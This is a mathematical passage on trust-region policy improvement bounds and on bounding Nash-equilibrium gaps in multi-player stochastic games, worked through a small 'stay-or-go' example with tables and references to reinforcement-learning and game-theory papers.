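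the amount of probability that the player moves from some actions to others. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the largest $D(s)$ over all states. Mixing with probability $\alpha$ never moves more than $\alpha$, so every such mixture is also within $\alpha$ in total variation. The converse fails. If a player chooses Left or Right by flipping a fair coin, mixing in "always Left" with probability 0.1 raises the chance of Left to 0.55, while a policy at a total variation distance of 0.1 can raise it to 0.6.

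A maximum over all states is hard to estimate from samples of play, so practical algorithms often use the average $\bar D=\sum_s d(s)D(s)$, where $d$ is the visitation distribution of the current joint policy. This average ignores states that current play never reaches. In the variant of the stay-or-go game where player 1 controls both states and plans to stay and keep, replacing Keep with Share changes the policy completely in $s_1$ but leaves the average distance at zero. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a large change in a very rare state to prove that no function of the expected change along a run of play can bound the largest change.

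Many algorithms limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, instead of total variation. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

The same inequality holds between the averages over visited states, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) show in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The resulting bound can be much larger than the true distance. If player 1 switches from always staying to going with probability 0.01, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is $-\ln 0.99\approx0.01$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the distance by 0.071, seven times its true value of 0.01. (The divergence from the new policy to the old one is infinite, because the old policy never goes.) For divergences above 2, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) instead uses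 $\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$, which never exceeds 1 but is weaker than Pinsker's bound for divergences below about 1.6.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models, limits the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ratio tracks total variation poorly. Raising a word fragment's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far beyond PPO's usual limits, but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability. Lowering another's from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within those limits, but moves 0.19.

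### The direct bound

Write $m(s)$ for the mean advantage of the new policy in state $s$. The current policy's mean advantage is zero, so we can subtract it freely:

$$m(s)=\sum_{a_i}\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)\,\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_i}\big(\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)-\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big)\,\bar A_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

The player has moved $D(s)$ of probability between actions. At best, all of it went from the worst action to the best one. Let the span $\sigma(s)$ be the difference between their advantages, where the worst action need only range over those the player currently uses, since no other action has probability to lose. If $\sigma$ is the largest span over all states, then $m(s)\le\alpha\sigma$ everywhere. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is the average of $m(s)$ over the deviation's visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. Therefore

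$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)\le\frac{\alpha\,\sigma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the current policy is deterministic, the action it chooses in each state has an advantage of zero. Then $\sigma$ equals the largest advantage $\delta$, and the direct bound is $\alpha$ times the bound from the one-step test.

Take the stay-or-go game with $q=1$, and let player 1 switch from always staying to going with probability $\alpha$. The span is 4, so the direct bound is $40\alpha$. We can also compute the gain exactly. Play is still in $s_0$ in round $t$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, so the expected discounted number of rounds there is $1/(0.1+0.9\alpha)$, and each has a mean advantage of $4\alpha$. The gain is

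$$\frac{4\alpha}{0.1+0.9\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0.01$ this is 0.367, against a bound of 0.4.

The average distance $\bar D$ cannot replace $\alpha$ in this bound. Suppose player 1 controls both states, staying gives a payoff of 0, and the current plan is again to stay and keep. Going has an advantage of 0 and sharing an advantage of 1, so $\sigma=1$. A deviation that goes with probability 0.01 and then always shares has $\bar D=0.01$. The formula would then give 0.1, but the true gain is 0.826, because the player rarely leaves $s_0$ but gets the full benefit of the changed policy in $s_1$ in every round after leaving.

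### The surrogate bound

The exact formula for the gain uses the deviation's visitation distribution $d'$. Replacing it with the current distribution $d$ gives an approximation that one can estimate from current play alone, which the literature calls the surrogate:

$$L_i(\pi_i')=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,m(s).$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error of this replacement for arbitrary nearby policies. The error is the sum of $(d'(s)-d(s))\,m(s)$ over states, divided by $1-\gamma$, so its size is at most the largest $|m(s)|$ times $\sum_s|d'(s)-d(s)|$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Both the largest $|m(s)|$ and the sum are small when the policies are close.

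Let $\xi$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Moving probability $\alpha$ between actions changes the mean advantage by at most $2\alpha\xi$, so $|m(s)|\le2\alpha\xi$.

To compare the visits, imagine running the old and new policies side by side on shared random numbers, arranged so that in any given state they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The two runs stay in the same states until the first time they choose differently. By round $t$ this has happened with probability at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Weighting round $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and adding up shows that the total variation distance between $d'$ and $d$ is at most

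$$\frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\le\frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

The sum of absolute differences is twice the total variation distance. Multiplying the pieces, as *Muesli* (2021) does in a short version of the proof, gives

$$\Big|V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)-L_i(\pi_i')\Big|\le\frac{4\gamma\xi\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the trust region penalty. Schulman and colleagues explain that it is quadratic in $\alpha$ because the surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the new policy acts differently from the old one. Errors come only from runs in which the two policies act differently at least twice.

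In the stay-or-go game at $q=1$, the game always stays in $s_0$ under current play, so the surrogate is $40\alpha$. With $\xi=4$, the penalty is $1440\alpha^2$.

| Probability of Go, $\alpha$ | True gain | Direct bound | Surrogate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.367 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.144 |
| 0.1 | 2.105 | 4 | 4 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 1440 |

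No value in this game exceeds 10, so the penalty is already useless at $\alpha=0.1$. Even at $\alpha=0.01$, the surrogate plus the penalty is 0.544, which is worse than the direct bound.

The surrogate bound is better when the player has little to gain in the states that play currently visits. Over all policies within $\alpha$, the surrogate is at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\sigma(s)$ over current visits, whereas the direct bound uses the largest $\sigma(s)$ over all states. If the span is zero in every visited state, only the penalty remains, and it is proportional to $\alpha^2$. This happens in the variant where player 1 controls both states and staying has a payoff of 0.5. No action is better than staying in $s_0$, while Share has an advantage of 1 in the unvisited $s_1$. With $\xi=5$, the surrogate bound for every deviation within $\alpha=0.001$ is 0.0018, and the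 direct bound is 0.01. At $\alpha=0.01$ the direct bound is better, at 0.1 compared with 0.18 for the surrogate bound.

### Guaranteeing progress and certifying an equilibrium

The bound first addressed a problem in learning from estimated values, where a greedy update, which picks the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state, can make a policy worse if some estimates are wrong. Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes the greedy policy into the current one with a small probability $\alpha$. They proved a lower bound on the improvement and chose $\alpha$ to make that bound large. Let $\mathbb A$ be the greedy policy's advantage, averaged over the current policy's visits to states. With rewards and values scaled as here, $\alpha=(1-\gamma)^2\mathbb A/4$ guarantees an improvement of at least $(1-\gamma)\mathbb A^2/8$. For player 1 at $q=1$, $\mathbb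 A=4$, so the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.01. The guaranteed improvement is then 0.2, and the actual improvement is 0.367.

Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee from mixtures to all stochastic policies. The improvement is at least the surrogate minus the penalty, so a learner that maximises this difference at every step never gets worse. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still presents the result as a lower bound that ensures steady improvement. The guarantee is conservative. In the stay-or-go game the difference is 0.256 at $\alpha=0.01$ and $-10.4$ at $\alpha=0.1$, and it peaks near $\alpha=0.014$. A learner relying on it would go about one time in seventy, although going at once is best. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following their theory would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm limits the average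 KL divergence instead and takes larger steps.

Certifying an equilibrium requires showing that the gain is at most the surrogate plus the penalty for every policy in the neighbourhood. A learner needs only the lower bound, the surrogate minus the penalty, and only for the policy it adopts. The proof above gives both bounds because it bounds the absolute error.

Achiam and colleagues state both sides explicitly, and they use the upper one for safety. They train simulated robots that must keep an expected cost below a limit, so they need to know how much the cost could rise after an update. Their penalty uses the average distance:

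$$\frac{2\gamma\,\max_s|m(s)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D.$$

The bound contains only one explicit factor of distance, because $m(s)$ can be large in rarely visited states even when its average is small. The guarantee is weak at the paper's settings, a discount factor of 0.995 and an average KL divergence of at most 0.01. The cost could exceed its limit by about 5,600 times the largest mean advantage in cost, while the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

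### Sharper penalties

The trust region penalty is smaller if we keep the factor $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ from the comparison of visits instead of replacing it with the smaller $1-\gamma$. In the stay-or-go game, this lowers the penalty from 0.144 to 0.132 at $\alpha=0.01$ and from 14.4 to 7.6 at $\alpha=0.1$.

Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, gain more from a different observation. The weights $d'$ and $d$ both add up to 1, so adding a constant to $m(s)$ in every state leaves the error unchanged. What matters is the range of $m$ over states, $R=\max_s m(s)-\min_s m(s)$, and the penalty becomes

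$$\frac{\gamma R\,\bar D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This gives 0.036 at $\alpha=0.01$ and 3.6 at $\alpha=0.1$. The proof also bounds the absolute error, so the sharper penalty gives an upper bound as well as a lower bound.

The two refinements combine, if we return to the maximum distance $\alpha$, into a penalty of

$$\frac{\gamma\alpha R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}.$$

In the stay-or-go game, this equals the surrogate's true error for every $\alpha$, so the lower side of the bound is exact. The upper side is exact in the variant where player 1 controls both states. If player 1 goes with probability $\alpha$ and shares with probability $\alpha$, the surrogate is $-50\alpha$ and the combined penalty is $54\alpha^2/(0.1+0.9\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$, the surrogate and the penalty add up to 4, which is the true gain from the full deviation. Therefore, no formula that uses only the surrogate, $\gamma$,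 $\alpha$ and $R$ can give a tighter bound in general.

The trust region penalty sometimes appears with a constant of 2 instead of 4, as in Qi and colleagues' restatement. Kakade and Langford proved the 2 for mixtures, where the mean advantage is $\alpha$ times that of the target policy and so at most $\alpha\xi$. The proofs for arbitrary nearby policies give 4.

Long horizons are a harder problem for these bounds. In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) observe that trust region algorithms perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1, where the penalty grows without bound. They replace one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in Achiam and colleagues' penalty with a coefficient that measures how long the starting state influences where play goes. If that influence fades quickly, the coefficient stays moderate as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the stay-or-go game, the coefficient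 is 9.2 when player 1 goes with probability 0.01 and 5.3 when the probability is 0.1, compared with 10 for the factor it replaces. The coefficient depends on the new policy's transitions, so a certificate for a whole neighbourhood would have to allow for the policy under which the starting state's influence fades most slowly.

Li and colleagues studied language models that write a response of $T$ word fragments and receive a single reward between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the penalty is $2T(T-1)\alpha^2$, which is 1,677 for 4,096 fragments and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each. They derived several alternatives, some of which use the divergence between whole responses so that the estimated shift in visits stops growing with length. The smallest penalty in their worked example is 8.2, or 4.1 with total variation measured directly. Both still exceed the largest possible reward,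 so even the improved bounds guarantee nothing unless the policy changes less than this.

### A small local gain and a small overall gain

The expected total reward from taking an action and then following the current policy lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the span is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The direct bound is therefore at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ in every game. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, this is 0.01. No player can gain more than 0.01 from a change of this size under any joint policy, even one in which every player always picks the worst available action.

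A small change in policy changes a player's payoff only slightly, so a small local gain is no evidence that a joint policy is close to equilibrium. At $q=1$, for example, player 1 gains at most 0.367 by changing its policy by a distance of 0.01, but gains 4 by going at once.

Nor can we recover the overall gain by scaling up the local one. Dividing 0.367 by 0.01 gives 36.7, about nine times too much. In the variant where player 1 controls both states, scaling errs in the other direction. Going with probability $x$ and sharing with probability $y$ changes player 1's value by

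$$\frac{x(9y-5)}{0.1+0.9x}.$$

The player's gain is never positive when $y$ is at most 5/9, so no policy within a total variation distance of 5/9 of the current one gains anything. However, going and sharing with certainty gains 4.

### Local Nash equilibrium

A joint policy is a local Nash equilibrium if, for some radius $r>0$, no player can gain by switching alone to a policy within distance $r$ of their current one. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) uses a definition of this kind for two-player zero-sum games. Every Nash equilibrium is a local one, but the converse is false. In the variant just described, staying and keeping is a local equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

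A player who considers only small adjustments has no reason to leave a local equilibrium. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) adds that local equilibria satisfying a further regularity condition persist under small changes to the game, so modest errors in modelling the players' payoffs do not eliminate them. The paper argues for studying local equilibria because checking every possible deviation is generally intractable when strategies form a continuous, non-convex set.

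The definition does not limit what a player can gain by deviating outside the radius, and the radius may be tiny. If staying gave a reward of 0.09 per round in the variant, the largest radius would shrink from 5/9 to 0.1. The joint policy would still count as a local Nash equilibrium, even though the full deviation would gain the player 8.1.

An approximate version therefore needs two numbers, a radius $r$ and the largest gain $\varepsilon$ allowed from deviations within it. By the direct bound, every joint policy qualifies once $\varepsilon$ reaches $r/(1-\gamma)^2$, so only a much smaller $\varepsilon$ is informative. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) discusses one definition in which the radius is so small that the payoff gradients hardly change within it. Stronger requirements quickly become computationally hard to meet. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024)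 considers general non-concave payoffs with strategies in $d$ dimensions. Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ can always find a point from which moves of length at most $r$ gain no more than $r^2/(16d^2)$.

In a finite stochastic game, a single player's value is not a concave function of the policy, but the Bellman equation still yields a best response to the other players' policies. If those policies and the rules are known and the state space is small enough, we can compute the most the player could gain by any change of policy, not just by a small one.

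## When the other players' policies are only roughly known or keep changing

The best-response calculation takes the other players' policies as given. Often a player has only an estimate of them from past play, and even an accurate estimate goes out of date if the others are still learning. We can compute the deviation gain against the assumed policies and bound the error in that gain.

Let $\hat\pi_{-i}$ be the policies that player $i$ assumes the others follow, and $\pi_{-i}$ the ones they really follow. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the two resulting distributions of the others' joint action:

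$$d=\max_s D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{-i}(\cdot\mid s),\hat\pi_{-i}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

### How far a value can move

Fix any stationary policy $\pi_i$ for player $i$. Let $V$ be its value against the true policies, $\hat V$ its value against the assumed ones, and $\Delta$ the largest difference between them in any state. Write $Q(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ for the expected total after the joint action $a$. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

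$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big[\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)-\hat\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\big]Q(s,a)$$
$$\qquad+\;\gamma\sum_a\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\hat\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

The top line is the effect of getting this round's action probabilities wrong. Since $Q$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, moving $d$ of probability changes its average by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. The bottom line is a discounted average of later differences, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta\le d/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and

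$$\Delta\le\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This holds for every policy that player $i$ might use. If no policy's value moves by more than this amount, the highest value doesn't either, so the same bound applies to the best-response value. The best-response value and the current value can move in opposite directions, so a deviation gain shifts by at most

$$\frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For large $d$ we can do a little better. Run the true and assumed policies side by side, as in the trust region proof. The others' actions first differ with probability at most $d$ in each round. From then on, the difference in rewards is worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ at that point. Discounting and adding up gives

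$$\Delta\le\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-d))},$$

which never exceeds the range of values. No smaller bound on $\Delta$ is possible in terms of $d$ and $\gamma$ alone. Suppose player $i$ earns 1 per round until a partner walks out, and nothing from that round on. If player $i$ assumes that the partner never leaves, and the partner in fact leaves with probability $d$ each round, the error equals this expression. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=0.01$ it is 0.917, compared with 1 from the simpler formula.

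With several other players, we usually know how far off each individual estimate is. Suppose that player $j$'s true policy is within $d_j$ of the assumed one in every state. We can pair the true and assumed actions so that player $j$'s differ with probability at most $d_j$. The joint actions differ only if at least one player's do, so

$$d\le\sum_{j\ne i}d_j.$$

The argument requires the players to randomize independently. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) also assumes this when combining the errors of several learned opponent models, with a separate maximum distance for each opponent.

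We can now bound the Nash gap near an exact equilibrium $\pi^*$. Suppose every player's policy is within $d$ of its counterpart in $\pi^*$, in every state. The others' joint policy is then within $(n-1)d$ of the equilibrium, so player $i$'s best-response value is at most $(n-1)d/(1-\gamma)^2$ above its equilibrium value. Player $i$'s current value depends on all $n$ policies, including its own. The subtraction above works equally well when all of them change, and shows that the current value is at most $nd/(1-\gamma)^2$ below its equilibrium value. At the equilibrium itself the best-response and current values are equal, so

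$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le\frac{(2n-1)\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two players and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is $300d$. It is uninformative once $d$ reaches $1/30$, because no gain can exceed 10. It can also be far larger than the actual gain. In the stay-or-go game, Stay with $q=5/9$ is an equilibrium from $s_0$, and raising $q$ by $d$ gives player 1 a gain of only $9d$. The bound requires closeness in every state, so policies that are close only in the states reached during play need separate treatment.

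### Responding to an estimate

Suppose player $i$ computes a best response to $\hat\pi_{-i}$ and plays it against $\pi_{-i}$. The policy may earn up to $d/(1-\gamma)^2$ less than player $i$ expected. The best response to the true policies may earn up to $d/(1-\gamma)^2$ more than that expectation. The player's true deviation gain is therefore at most $2d/(1-\gamma)^2$. If the policy falls short of a best response to the estimate by up to $\eta$, the bound becomes

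$$g_i(\pi;s)\le\eta+\frac{2d}{(1-\gamma)^2}\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

If every player responds to an estimate in this way, the Nash gap is at most the largest of these bounds. The players' estimates don't have to agree, as long as each is close to the other players' actual policies.

The estimate can also be implicit. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which players learn without knowing they have opponents. It shows that each player's new policy is approximately a best response to the others' policies from the previous phase. With high probability, an upper bound on the error shrinks roughly geometrically from some phase on. But even an exact best response to the previous phase's policies is out of date if the others have since changed their policies, and that change counts towards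 $d$ in the bound above.

The stay-or-go game shows why we bound the loss in value instead of the error in the policy. Player 1's best response jumps from Stay to Go at $q=5/9$, so a tiny error in estimating $q$ near that threshold can lead player 1 to choose the wrong action. The best-response value, $\max(5,9q)$, changes continuously with $q$. At $q=0.56$, a player who always stays is at the maximum total variation distance of 1 from the best response, but can gain only 0.04 by switching to Go.

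This jump matters in *Nash without Numbers* (2026) because the paper studies games without numerical payoffs, where deviation gains are not available. It considers measuring each player's distance from the set of best responses instead, but this distance may be discontinuous. A regularized best response, which changes smoothly with the others' policies, restores continuity.

The stricter ε-well-supported equilibrium has a similar problem, because it requires every action a player ever uses to be within ε of the best one. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) points out that a small change in strategies changes the ε of an ordinary ε-Nash equilibrium only slightly, but can change the ε of a well-supported one much more. If a player in a matrix game puts probability 0.001 on an action worth 0 and the rest on an action worth 1, the player can gain only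 0.001 by deviating, but the well-supported ε is 1.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

Suppose player 1 believes that $q=0.5$ when it is really 0.6. Staying is worth 5 and going appears to be worth 4.5, so player 1 stays. Going is actually worth 5.4, so player 1 loses 0.4 by staying. The distance $d$ is 0.1, and the general bound is $2\times0.1\times100=20$, twice the range of values.

The general bound allows for the possibility that one wrong guess about the others' actions can affect all later rewards. That can't happen with Player 2, whose actions affect rewards but not the next state. When this is true of all the other players, a wrong guess changes each round's expected reward by at most $d$ and doesn't change how often each state is visited. A value then changes by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, and the gain from deviating changes by at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 in this case.

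We can reduce the bound further by using more of the game's structure. The value of staying doesn't depend on player 2, and going gives no reward in the first round. The only possible error is in the value of going, which changes by $9\times0.1=0.9$. Subtracting the 0.5 by which staying appeared better leaves 0.4, which is exactly what player 1 loses.

For cases in between, let $\kappa$ be the most that the others' actions in a single round can change player $i$'s expected total from that round on, whatever player $i$'s policy. The derivation then shows that the value shifts by at most $d\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is useful when the others can influence where play goes next but can't greatly change player $i$'s expected future total.

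The following table shows how small $d$ must be to guarantee that a player who best-responds to the estimate can gain at most 0.1 by deviating.

| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | Largest $d$ in general | Largest $d$ if the others affect only rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 0.00000005 | 0.00005 |

These requirements are hard to meet when estimating a policy from observed play. If an opponent has two actions and we estimate their probabilities from $N$ observed choices in a state, the standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt N)$. Reducing it to 0.0005 takes up to a million observations of that state, and reducing it to 0.000005 takes up to ten billion. If the opponent's actions affect only rewards, these numbers fall to ten thousand and a million.

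### When every player updates at once

During training, all players may change their policies at once. If each policy changes by at most $\alpha$ in every state, then by the argument behind the $(2n-1)d$ bound, the Nash gap changes by at most $(2n-1)\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. For two players with $\gamma=0.9$, an update of $\alpha=0.0001$ can add up to 0.03 to the gap. An upper bound on the gap computed earlier in training must be raised by this amount for each later update of that size.

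Each update is also meant to improve the learner's own value. The single-player trust region bound can establish this only if the other players' policies stay fixed. In the stay-or-go game, suppose player 1 always stays and $q=0.6$. Switching to Go would raise player 1's value from 5 to 5.4, and switching to Keep would raise player 2's value starting from $s_1$. If both players switch at once, player 1's value falls to 0.

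Wen and colleagues extended the trust region bound to simultaneous changes. Let player $i$ move by at most $\alpha_i$ and the others' joint policy by at most $\alpha_{-i}$, in total variation. Then

$$V_i^{\pi'}(\mu)-V_i^\pi(\mu)\ge L_i(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma\xi_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\alpha_i+\alpha_{-i}-\alpha_i\alpha_{-i}\big)^2.$$

Here $L_i$ is the surrogate, which uses everyone's new action probabilities but the old state-visit frequencies. The expression in brackets equals $1-(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_{-i})$. It bounds the probability that at least one player's action changes when we pair old and new actions to match as often as possible. If two players each change their policies by a small $\alpha$, the expression is about $2\alpha$, so the penalty is about four times the single-player one. With $n$ players, the penalty is up to $n^2$ times the single-player one.

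We can check this in the stay-or-go game. Player 1's initial policy is always to stay, and $q=0.5$. Player 1 then changes to going with probability 0.01, and player 2 raises $q$ to 0.51. The surrogate predicts that player 1's value will fall by 0.05, and the penalty is 0.071, compared with 0.018 if only player 1 had changed policy. Player 1 is therefore guaranteed to lose no more than 0.121, and the actual loss is 0.038.

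The constant $\xi_i$ also grows, because it is the largest absolute advantage over joint actions, without averaging over the other players' actions. In matching pennies, if both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, the averaged advantages are zero, but $\xi_i$ is 0.5 when a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Wen and colleagues note that $\xi_i$ can be very large when the players' interests conflict.

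One method adds a step to the learning algorithm. Each player proposes an update, and the algorithm constructs a small matrix game in which every player chooses between its old and proposed policies. Each player then mixes the two policies according to the equilibrium of this game. The resulting policies satisfy a stability condition that rules out strict minima of the payoffs but does not bound the Nash gap.

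Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, analyzed teams of $N$ agents with a shared reward, each of which acts on its own local state. They wanted to explain why PPO works well when each agent clips its own probability ratio and ignores the changes in its teammates' policies. Their lower bound on the change in one agent's value is a sum of surrogate terms, one for each agent's update, minus a penalty of

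$$\frac{2N\gamma\,\xi\,\alpha_{\Sigma}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In this bound, $\alpha_\Sigma$ is the sum of the agents' average policy changes, and $\xi$ bounds the advantages under all the transition probabilities that arise as the agents update. If every agent changes its policy by the same amount, $\alpha_\Sigma$ is proportional to $N$ and the penalty grows as $N^2$. Sun and colleagues conclude that the team's total policy change should stay within a fixed limit, so each agent's clipping range should shrink as the team grows.

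They tested this on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat tasks for teams of simulated soldiers. With a clipping range of 0.1, the average change in each policy stayed below 0.2. Without clipping, the changes were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. At a fixed range of 0.1, the summed change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, as assumed in the theory. A range of 0.1 also gave the highest returns on four maps, while training with ranges of 0.5 and 1.0 soon stalled, especially with many agents. For maps with 10 or 27 agents, they recommend smaller ranges, such as 0.03 to 0.08. With 5 or 8 agents, a range of 0.01 could make the steps too small for effective learning.

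Clipping didn't strictly enforce the limits. Some ratios exceeded 1.2 with a clipping range of 0.1 and reached 1.6 with a range of 0.3, and they spread further with more optimization passes over the data. Clipping the team's joint action ratio worked better than clipping each agent's ratio separately, even with 27 agents. Sun and colleagues suggest that dividing the budget equally among agents may be inefficient.

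The experiments support smaller steps for larger teams, but the formal guarantee is very weak at these step sizes. With ten agents, a summed change of 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 99,000 times $\xi$. The experiments measured the team's success, which can be high even if one agent could gain by deviating.

### Opponents who are still learning

If the others change their policies during play, $d$ is no longer a single number. Let $d_t$ be the largest distance between their true and assumed policies in round $t$. The side-by-side argument still works and bounds the shift in a value by

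$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_t.$$

If the others start at the assumed policies and then drift by at most $\delta$ per round, $d_t\le t\delta$ and the shift is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^3$. This is $900\delta$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $990{,}000\,\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. As before, a deviation gain can shift by twice as much. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound keeps the gain's shift below 0.1 only if the others drift by less than about 0.000056 per round.

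Some learning algorithms deliberately make the players' policies change slowly. In the matrix-game version of Chen and colleagues' algorithm, each player estimates its actions' payoffs from experience and gradually moves its policy towards a smoothed best response. The policy must move much more slowly than the estimates, so that each player faces an almost stationary opponent. In their basic analysis, how much more slowly depends on how random the smoothed responses are. With two actions and a temperature of 1, the policy's step size can be at most about 1/19,000 of the step size for the estimates. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the responses closer to exact best responses, this limit falls below $10^{-28}$. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since players hardly ever try actions that look bad, which is why their $\varepsilon^{-8}$ sample bound requires added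 exploration.

In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026), each player updates its estimates of action values quickly, its policy more slowly, and its estimates of state values more slowly still. The players see the state and their own payoffs, but not each other's actions. The policies converge to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games with any number of players who all receive the same reward.

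The remaining error is proportional to the exploration rate $\rho$, the probability with which each player picks an action at random. In the limit, no player can gain by switching to another policy that also explores at rate $\rho$. Dropping the exploration changes the player's own policy by at most $\rho$, so by the value bound it adds at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the gain, which may explain why the error scales with $\rho$.

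These results rely on every player using the same kind of algorithm. When opponents can play arbitrarily, researchers usually measure a learner by its regret, the total shortfall from some benchmark. For external regret, the benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight. Dividing external regret by the number of episodes gives the learner's average deviation gain against the policies the opponent actually used.

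*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner who plays $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds each and never sees the opponent's actions. It cites a lower bound on external regret that grows as the smaller of $\sqrt{2^H K}$ and $K$. With 40 rounds per episode, the learner may need more than a trillion episodes before the amount it could gain on average by switching to a better fixed policy becomes small. So no general method can quickly bring such a learner's deviation gain down to a small value if the opponent keeps changing.

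They therefore use a weaker benchmark, the value the learner could guarantee if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the policies it actually used there. If the opponent's policy is fixed, this is the best-response value, so the average regret is again the learner's average gain from deviating. When the opponent's policies vary more, the benchmark is lower, and we can infer less from a small regret about the gain from deviating.

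Ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the game, their algorithm's regret is at most

$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\}.$$

Here $C$ is the distance between the opponent's policies and one fixed reference policy, summed over all rounds, and $L$ is one plus the number of times the opponent switches policies. An opponent who switches once has $L=2$, even if $C$ is large. The algorithm doesn't need either number in advance. With a million episodes, the leading term is about 1,000 against a fixed opponent and 10,000 in the worst case.

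In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proved in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* that regret of order $\sqrt K$ is possible even in the worst case, although their algorithm is too slow to be practical. They also showed why the older approach, which averages past outcomes in each state, has trouble when the opponent's behavior changes. Suppose a state causes no loss for the first 990,000 of a million rounds, and then the opponent makes every visit cause a loss of 1. The running average never rises above 0.01, so over the last 10,000 rounds the learner counts a total loss of less than 100 instead of 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would fix this but make the estimates noisier.

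None of these benchmarks accounts for opponents who react to the learner's actions. When two tit-for-tat players meet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each could do better in hindsight by defecting if the other's moves stayed the same, but the other would retaliate. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for these reactions. In the paper's example, tit-for-tat has low regret by this measure and earns 0.6 per round, while minimizing external regret leads both players to defect and earn 0.2.

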